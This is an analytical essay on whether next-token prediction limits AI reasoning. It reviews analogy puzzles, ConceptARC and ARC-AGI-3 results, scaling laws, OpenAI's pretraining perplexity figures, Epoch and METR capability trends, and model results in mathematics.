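Brain recordings show that people, like language models, predict upcoming words. In 1980, Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported that an out-of-place word, such as "socks" at the end of "He spread the warm bread with socks", produces a distinctive electrical response about 400 milliseconds later. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues published recordings from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. Brain activity before a word began carried some information about which word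 was coming.

Part of that signal may reflect the words already heard rather than a prediction, because neighbouring words are related and activity that reflects one also carries information about the next. Even if the brain constantly predicts words while listening, it may use quite different processes to plan a journey or check a proof. Brains and language models both predict the next word, but this doesn't settle how either reasons.

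### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

Most people who are told that abc changes to abd say that ijk should change to ijl, replacing the last letter with the one that follows it. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched human accuracy on puzzles of this kind. But such puzzles have been published for decades, so GPT-3 might have learned typical answers without learning to apply the relation to new material.

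Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), used altered alphabets and larger steps between letters to make letter-string problems that were less likely to be in the training data. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), tested people and three GPT models on shuffled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols, and included questions to check that they understood the new order. For example, if b and u swap places, part of the alphabet runs r, s, t, b, v. If the pattern is "replace the last letter with its successor", rst should then become rsb.

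That example works only if the first pair also follows the new order, as when auc becomes aud. People had little difficulty with such changes to the problems. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) say both studies found that the models were not robust to variations that did not affect human performance.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers another explanation. Finding a successor in a shuffled alphabet requires counting along a list, and models of that time were bad at this. GPT-4 solved the altered puzzles about as well as people when it could run code to do the counting, but did significantly worse without code.

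This makes it hard to argue that GPT-4 couldn't work out the analogy. People can count along the printed alphabet with a finger, and the code gave GPT-4 a similar aid for counting. Still, people managed without writing a program, so their reasoning was more robust than GPT-4's. None of these GPT models was a reasoning model, which could count in its chain of thought.

### Right answers from unintended rules

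In 2019, François Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes an early comparison in which people solved 91% of these tasks and GPT-4 solved 25%.

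Beger and colleagues gave the tasks to three reasoning models and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. They classified each rule by hand as capturing the intended idea, fitting the examples in an unintended way, or being wrong. The models could run Python code and received the grids as numbers that stood for colours. The human data came from people who had seen pictures, and their score of 73% counts only first attempts.

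| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one task, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest values, sort them by number and take the second smallest. This fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. But the numbers were arbitrary codes for colours, so the rule would fail on a row where the middle colour had a different code.

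The human figure is less certain than it looks in the table, because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than 20 points. People shown rows of numbers might also have used numerical shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

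When the models worked from images without Python, all three got only 4% to 6% of the grids right. With Python, o3 got 29.2% right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. Accuracy therefore understates o3's ability at abstraction when it works from images, although it overstates that ability when o3 works from numbers.

A rule that works by accident should fail on further examples. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested several reasoning models that anyone can download on 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

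Qwen3.5-27B would complete all ten grids about 1% of the time if its mistakes were spread evenly and independently, and about 63% of the time if it either knew a rule perfectly or failed completely. Its actual rate is between the two, which suggests that it often had a rule that was partly right or that it applied unreliably. People would also make some mistakes when filling in ten grids.

Mondorf and colleagues found that tasks formed clusters inside the models according to what happens to the objects, such as moving, removing or recolouring them. These clusters grouped together tasks that ConceptARC's designers had assigned to different concepts. So the models form abstractions that cover many different tasks, but these don't always match the designers' concepts.

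### Games without instructions

ConceptARC presents all its examples at once, but in ARC-AGI-3, a later test from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, the solver has to gather its own evidence by playing small turn-based games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the solver receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. The solver has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win.

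ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study with 458 participants. People solved all 135 of the benchmark's games without instructions, although that doesn't mean each participant could solve every game.

The score measures how efficiently a player learns and plays. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the score for a completed level is

(human actions / model actions)²

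The human baseline comes from roughly the middle of the tested group. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The maximum score on a level is 115%, which requires about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published at the launch in March 2026, describes a stricter baseline, set by the second-best of ten first-time players, and a maximum score of 100% per level. It also mentions a plan to limit models to five times the human number of actions. A model that used every allowed action but finished every level would still score 4%, so scores below 1% would mean that models failed to finish most levels.

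| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Official | about 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Zeng and colleagues' history of the scores gives the launch figure as 0.51%, whereas The Decoder's first report gave 0.37% for the best model. The July score for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and both September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An easier human baseline might have raised the later scores somewhat, but not from 0.5% to 62.7%. If the baseline rose from 10 actions to 14, the score of a model that needed 100 actions would rise only from 1% to 2%.

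A model could score 62.7% in several ways, for example by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing a long context, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compress older material when the record gets too long.

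Under the Standard harness, a model is like a player who forgets their thoughts after each turn and has to rely on a notebook. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its Standard score from 38.6% to 62.7%, but it scored above 98% at both settings with the Provider Adapter. Much of Astra's shortfall under the Standard harness evidently came from lacking access to its own earlier work.

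The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) separates the harness from the model too sharply, because the harness preserved reasoning that the model had produced. By contrast, a harness built for particular games may not help with others. In a test that The Decoder described at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

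OpenAI had already complained about lost reasoning in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning retained. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Sol's official score of 7.8%, which would make it a fivefold increase. Zeng and colleagues give Sol's score on the public games as 13.3%, about a third of 38.3%, which fits OpenAI's title better. The 38.3% therefore probably came from the public games, so it isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2% on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

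Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, as long as the testers report them. ARC Prize publishes results from the two harnesses separately because the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer could get from the system.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The gain over September's result would be 0.1 points if the new score came from the Provider Adapter harness, or 37 points if it came from the Standard harness.

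ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure presumably comes from the Provider Adapter runs, since a model that efficient under the Standard harness should have scored far more than 62.7%. Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. These rules are close to the kind of world model that LeCun says planning requires.

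These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as people do. But the score counts only actions within a game, not the practice before it or the calculation between moves. Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and its training may have included similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its lead over its predecessor was much smaller, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Human players also bring years of experience to a new game, including experience of other games.

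### How much data a child receives

LeCun compares the text used to train a large language model with what a child sees in the first four years of life. He puts the training text at about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second.

Text: 20 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 6 × 10¹³ bytes

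Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

On these figures, the child has received nearly twice as much data through the eyes as the model has from text. LeCun concludes that a system can't reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

Counting words reverses the comparison. If a child hears 10 million words a year and a token is about three-quarters of a word, the child has heard the equivalent of about 53 million tokens by the age of four. The model has had nearly 400,000 times as much language. The child learns language far more efficiently, but these counts don't show how much of that efficiency depends on seeing the world.

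A byte count also overstates what the eyes provide, because visual data are highly redundant. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, nearly all of it the same. If only 1% of the visual bytes carried anything new, the child's total would be about 2% of the model's. Text is repetitive too, though, and repetition can be informative, since a wall that stays in place is evidence that objects persist.

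A stronger objection is that people blind from birth learn to speak, reason and do mathematics without any of those 10¹⁴ bytes. They do learn from touch, sound and the results of their own movements, so a defender of LeCun's conclusion can argue that acting in the world is what matters, but that argument no longer relies on the amount of data passing through the optic nerve.

Current models also train on images, so a limit on what text can teach might not apply to them. Beger and colleagues' results suggest that in 2025 such training still hadn't given models anything like human skill at reading a simple grid. But a shortage of information in text is a problem with the data and doesn't show that prediction itself is limited, since developers can turn images and video into tokens and train a model to predict those.

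### Different methods, slower learning and lower limits

Models do some tasks differently from people, as their rules for ConceptARC show, but a different method can be at least as efficient. Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn its games, regardless of the method it used.

Inefficient learning does not imply a lower limit on ability. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human Go player, though it needed far more practice than a person could get. It played nearly five million games against itself in its first three days of training, while a professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

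Slow learning becomes a limit when examples are scarce. AlphaGo Zero could generate as many games as it needed, but a disease that only 50 people have provides at most 50 cases to learn from. A system that needs a thousand cases will fail unless it can apply what it has learned elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability on small games, where a wrong move uses up one action and the result appears immediately. Many scientific and practical problems allow only a few attempts, and each result may take months.

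## Measurements of progress and plateaus over time

If next-token prediction imposes a ceiling, models should eventually stop improving, however much data and computing power developers add. Researchers look for this plateau by measuring how well base models predict text and how difficult a task the finished systems can complete. The two measures can diverge, as they did from 2023 to late 2025, when OpenAI's base models barely improved at prediction but the systems built on them became far more capable.

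### What more scale buys

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as developers scale it up. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues gave this relation a form that researchers still use:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the log-perplexity after pretraining, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. Researchers estimate E and the other constants from many training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, so a developer who increases only model size or only data eventually gains very little.

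The computing power needed for training, C, is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer increases N and D in balance, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls approximately as 1/C^a, so halving that loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much computing power.

| Exponent a | To halve the reducible loss | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 1 million times the computing power | 10^20 times |
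| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

Suppose the irreducible loss is 0.5, a model's loss is 0.9 and the exponent is 0.1. With 1,000 times the computing power, the loss falls to about 0.7. Another factor of 1,000 brings it to about 0.6. Gains this small could lead a company to stop scaling, but under the formula the loss would keep falling toward 0.5 with more computing power.

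A person or any other system predicting the same text would also face the floor E. But researchers estimate E by extending a curve beyond the models they have trained. If transformers had a weakness that scale couldn't fix, the fitted E would include it, and researchers couldn't tell from the curve alone how much of the fitted value came from the text.

### The argument from small exponents

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that scaling laws severely limit how far models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. They conclude that making models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". The table shows why small exponents are a concern. If a model's error rate fell as slowly as its reducible loss does at an exponent of 0.1, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would take 10 billion times the computing power.

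Coveney and Succi also propose a reason for the small exponents. A network can turn inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) into outputs that don't. They think this ability accounts for much of what networks can learn, but that it may also cause errors to accumulate. They also cite Calude and Longo's observation that spurious correlations multiply rapidly as any data set grows, whatever the data are about.

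The second point is a weak explanation for a limit on prediction. Accidental correlations in the training data don't help a model predict new text. If larger data sets mainly taught models such correlations, the loss on text kept out of training would stop improving, but it has continued to fall with scale. Coveney and Succi think future AI can avoid the decline they describe if researchers pay much more attention to the structure of the problems they study.

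The main difficulty is inferring reliability from loss. Log-perplexity barely reflects a single decisive step, the same weakness that affected Yue and colleagues' comparison of solutions. If a model's probability for the one token on which a 1,000-token proof depends rises from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0045, even though the model goes from nearly always missing the step to nearly always finding it. A model could also reduce its loss by the same amount by guessing variable names slightly better, without becoming more useful.

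Models can also be made more reliable without scaling up pretraining. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, sampling each move until one answer leads by three votes raises accuracy per move from 99% to about 99.9999%, if the errors are independent. This takes a few extra samples per move, not billions of times the computing power. Voting works only where the right answer is already the most common one, so Coveney and Succi's worry remains more serious for questions a model consistently gets wrong.

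### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was larger than its predecessors, and many users found the improvement disappointing for the price.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that the era of pretraining was ending because developers had run out of internet data, according to Dean Ball's summary in a podcast that month, published as Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*. Nathan Lambert, who led later-stage training at the Allen Institute for AI, qualified this summary. As he understood it, Sutskever had said that pretraining "as we know it" was ending, meaning the period when developers could scale quickly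 by taking more text from the internet.

Earlier that year, the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. That stock of text is 15 times the 20 trillion tokens that LeCun gave as the training data for a large language model. A 15-fold increase in data would cut the data term in the scaling law by about 24% if the exponent for data were 0.1, and by about 56% if it were 0.3.

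So the supply of text could become an obstacle even if it never runs out completely. But it would be an obstacle for any system that learns mainly from human writing, whatever its training objective. Developers can also train on images, newly commissioned material, or model-generated solutions that programs have checked.

Complaints about a slowdown returned when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called the model "uneventful". Its author had drafted the essay before the launch and afterwards saw no reason to change the existing points. The one new point was that GPT-5 now selected which questions needed long reasoning and, according to many users, often chose badly, even though it could solve doctoral-level problems.

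The evidence for a plateau consisted of impressions, leaks and estimates. Outsiders found new models less exciting than they had hoped, but lacked the loss measurements that would show whether pretraining itself had stalled.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on text from its own codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the text as a fixed snapshot of code that the company kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he chose these numbers because OpenAI relies on them most to judge pretraining progress.

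| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the token that came next | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Major results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

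The third column is e raised to minus the log-perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. Small differences per token multiply over a long text. With a log-perplexity gap of 0.15 per token, the model at 0.76 gives an average 100-token stretch of this code about e^15, or 3.3 million, times the probability that GPT-4 gives it.

The loss fell unevenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, which he attributes to its size. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, had dropped a great deal by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an unreleased internal model.

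On this evidence, people who said in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had slowed were largely right, but the slowdown was not a permanent limit. Raschka, who had argued throughout that pretraining was boring but not plateauing, thinks the figures support his view.

The cause of the acceleration in 2026 is less clear. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI systems had contributed meaningfully to designing its most recent models. The chart plots the loss against time, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation, which would show whether each improvement had come to need less computation or OpenAI had simply used much more. Without that plot, the steep fall in loss is compatible with the discouraging exponents in the scaling law.

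The curve is even harder to interpret because its floor, the irreducible loss, is unknown. With an exponent of 0.1 and no better methods, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would represent about 6 times as much computing power if the irreducible loss were zero, about 95 times as much if it were 0.5, and about 750 times as much if it were 0.6. OpenAI doesn't know which of these values is closest, so nobody can tell from the curve how much room for improvement is left.

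### Doubts about the curve

Toby Ord, who has also studied trends in agents' success rates, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, which reports his concern, calls this possible but unlikely, though it notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out data.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may distort the chart. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same code into fewer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a file had 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910 for the file. A new model that predicted the file equally well would have a loss of 910/950, or 0.958, per token,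 and would seem worse. If the chart has this problem, it hides some real improvement in the flat stretch after 2023. The later fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 would need another explanation, unless the tokenizer changed again.

The choice of test text also affects the results. OpenAI warns that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. The same concern applies, more weakly, to recent models, because a developer who adds more code to the training data will get a lower loss on code even if the model gets no better at history or medicine. A loss curve for general text would show how much of the 2026 drop in loss was specific to programming.

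OpenAI lists four weaknesses of its own:

- Companies train on different data and use different test sets, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to a task that anyone cares about.
- It leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the irreducible loss.

Microsoft has shown that companies can sometimes compare their models' prediction losses directly. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The comparison is direct because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this a special case and suggested that companies with different tokenizers might report bits per byte. This measure divides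 the total loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens, so it doesn't matter how each tokenizer splits the text.

PYMNTS also reports a caution from researchers at Google DeepMind that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, which follows from what pretraining rewards.

Pachocki nevertheless argues that perplexity could help companies agree on limits to development, because he expects each large fall to bring surprising new abilities. His post pairs scores with abilities, which is suggestive, but OpenAI made the pairings after seeing what the models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which score. Training methods, available tools and computing power all improved over the same period, so a few points on a curve can't show that the lower loss caused the new abilities. Pachocki did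 state his expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but "further transformative capabilities" is too vague to refute easily.

### Better systems on similar base models

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predicted OpenAI's code about equally well, but GPT-5.2 could do much more, mainly because of training and methods that base-model perplexity doesn't measure. The test gives a base model existing code and scores its prediction of each token from a single forward pass. The model can't write notes, try an approach and abandon it, or run a program, so chain of thought doesn't affect the score. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect it either, because OpenAI's series covers only base models.

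The flat stretch in the curve shows that a finished system can keep improving while prediction plateaus, but it doesn't show how far pretraining still set the limit. GPT-4's base model may already have contained everything that GPT-5.2 could do, and later training may only have brought it out, as Yue and colleagues' experiments on small models suggest. But equal perplexity on one company's code doesn't mean equal knowledge. The later base model may have been trained on more mathematics, longer documents or more worked solutions, and the test may not have detected the difference.

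Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines results from o1 and from experiments in which a model made many attempts at each problem. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, each additional percentage point typically multiplied the computing power required by a roughly constant factor. If going from 20% to 30% multiplied the computing power by ten, going from 30% to 80% at the same rate would multiply it by a further 100,000. Published charts can make this look like steady progress because they put computing power on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten takes up the same width.

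The curve must also flatten near the top, since no score can exceed 100%. As with pretraining, the curve applies only to a given model, and a better-trained successor may reach the same score with much less computation.

### Indexes and time horizons

To follow finished systems over several years, researchers have to deal with tests that become too easy. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and assumes that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

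expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

The constant s measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link the tests, as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

METR fits a curve to a model's success rates to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human.

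| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

GPT-5 seemed unremarkable to some users, but its time horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's. On Epoch's index, the best score rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, 12 from o1 to GPT-5 and 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates growth after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither analysis suggests a plateau in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose steeply during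 2026.

The index has no natural unit, however, so a ten-point gain near the bottom may not represent the same improvement as one near the top. The size of a gain also depends partly on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. With another reasonable curve, the models would probably stay in much the same order, but some of the distances between them would change. The index is therefore better evidence that progress continued than that it accelerated. Companies also train their models for the kinds of problem that appear in benchmarks, which can raise the index more than it raises performance elsewhere.

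METR's time horizons use a unit that is easier to understand, but the latest ones are close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, a correction to METR's method lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the January figures, including GPT-5's 214 minutes, are somewhat uncertain. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. If the next few models it tests all scored "at least 16 hours", the chart would look flat because METR had too few longer tasks.

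Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's software tasks are contrived and that its human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of its peers. If those people were unusually fast or slow, every time horizon would be wrong by a similar factor, but the doubling time would not change. An error that differed between short and long tasks would also distort the trend.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a problem that grows as models improve. It counts only 14 METR tasks that take people between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours, so solving one more raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. The tasks' topics are public, and most tasks in that range involve cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could produce or buy training data on these topics without seeing the tasks themselves. OpenAI has openly worked on both skills. This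 needn't be cheating, since customers want these skills too, but it means a longer horizon on METR's tasks may not imply an equally longer horizon in law or biology.

### Questions that more scale didn't solve

Averages can rise while some questions remain out of reach. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked for such questions in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 26 open models, with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four benchmarks and at image sizes from 224 pixels to 8K. They then fitted a version of the scaling law to the share of wrong answers:

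error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the size of the language component, R is the number of tokens the model converts the image into, and e∞ is the error that would remain if both grew without limit. The researchers call a high e∞ a "cognitive ceiling".

| Type of task | Mean floor | Fits with a floor of at most 0.01 | Fits with a floor of at least 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.073 | 72% | 20% |
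| Reasoning | 0.155 | 53% | 33% |

The mean floor was twice as high for reasoning as for perception, but the median for both was 0.001, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. The percentages imply that there were 25 perception fits and 15 reasoning fits, and that five of each had a floor of 0.20 or more. The difference between the means depends on a few sets of tasks, and most of the reasoning fits show no sign of a ceiling.

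The floors are also extrapolated from only four to six model sizes per series. If error fell in proportion to 1/N^0.05, where N is the number of parameters, going from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters would reduce it from 30% to only about 24%. Over that range, such slow improvement, which has no ceiling, is hard to distinguish from a curve that levels off at 20%.

Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through each series of models, which doesn't require this extrapolation. In 30.7% of the 19,890 combinations of question and series, average accuracy over all model and image sizes was below 20%. This share was higher for reasoning (42.2%) than for perception (26.5%). On these questions, the average probability of the right answer rose by only 0.014 between the quarter of settings with the least computing power and the quarter with the most, compared with 0.239 on questions of intermediate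 difficulty.

The researchers overstate slightly when they describe the first group as questions that stay wrong at every scale they tested. In a series with six model sizes, a question that only the largest model answered correctly, at every image size, would have an average accuracy of about 17% and still count as beyond the reach of scaling. The tiny average gain suggests that such cases are uncommon, but 32.1% of the group gained more than 0.05, while 27.8% lost more than 0.05.

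An accuracy below 20% on multiple-choice questions is odd, because random guessing among four options would give 25%. Models that do worse than that must favor a particular wrong answer. They might all misread the image in the same way, or the answer key might be wrong, in which case better reasoning wouldn't raise the score. Reading text in images had floors near zero in most settings, whereas reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite pictures had a fitted floor of 0.78. A weakness this specific could come from a lack of annotated aerial pictures in the training data, which adding parameters wouldn't fix.

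These models are also much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the study varied their size and image resolution but not the length of their reasoning or their training for correct answers. The study is good evidence that enlarging a model of a given design barely reduces some errors. A ceiling for language models in general would have to persist when the design and training change too.

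In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though other measures were rising. If he is right, gains on benchmarks had not yet carried over to research, which is less tidy and matters most for future progress. His essay appeared before OpenAI published its perplexity figures. The company could now test whether lower perplexity improves research performance by giving the same research tasks to finished systems built on base models from before and after perplexity fell in 2026.

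## Reports of new mathematics and science from models

An open research problem has no published answer for a model to copy, so it is a good test of the claim that a predictor of human text can't produce what no human has written. In 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, put a version of that claim in mathematical form. According to Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, he puts AI's limit somewhere between amateur and professional human creativity. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, and outsiders have checked some of them.

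### A limit of one quarter

Cropley treats creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity* gives his example of a sentence whose most probable last word is "mat". That word fits but surprises nobody, while "red wrench" is surprising but makes little sense. If p is the probability of the next word, its effectiveness is p and its novelty is 1 − p, so

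creativity = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The squared term can't be negative, so the highest possible score is 0.25, which a word gets only when its probability is 0.5. Words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.09.

The algebra is right, but the definitions are poor. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia, the formula rates the wrong answer as highly effective.

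Novelty is a bigger problem, because a new idea can consist of very predictable words. For over a decade, the best theorem about small gaps between primes stated that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the number to 240, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped to lower it to 186. The new theorem differs from the old one only in the number. A model trained only on the earlier literature might give 186 a probability of 0.001. After a chain of thought that derives the bound, the same model might give it 0.99. The formula would then give the result a novelty of 0.01, although it is just as new to mathematics.

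Scoring whole texts instead of words doesn't help. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−46. This measure therefore rates every long text, even a routine committee report, as almost perfectly novel and almost useless.

The formula also can't separate models from people. A program could estimate the probability of each word in a great novel, and none of those words would score above 0.25 either. The University of South Australia (2025) announced that models will never rival the most creative individuals, but Cropley would need to measure people and models on the same scale to show that the novelist exceeds the limit, and the formula doesn't provide one.

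### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version with 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If those errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, and the early score of 5% would be equivalent to about 9% on a test without errors. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise.

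The test probably left out two of the 43 problems, because Astra's score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and the scores of Claude Fable 5 (87.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (73.2%) in OpenAI's table also match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

This is strong evidence against a low ceiling on mathematical ability. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, and checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish a proof from a good guess. Open problems are a better test of whether models can produce something new.

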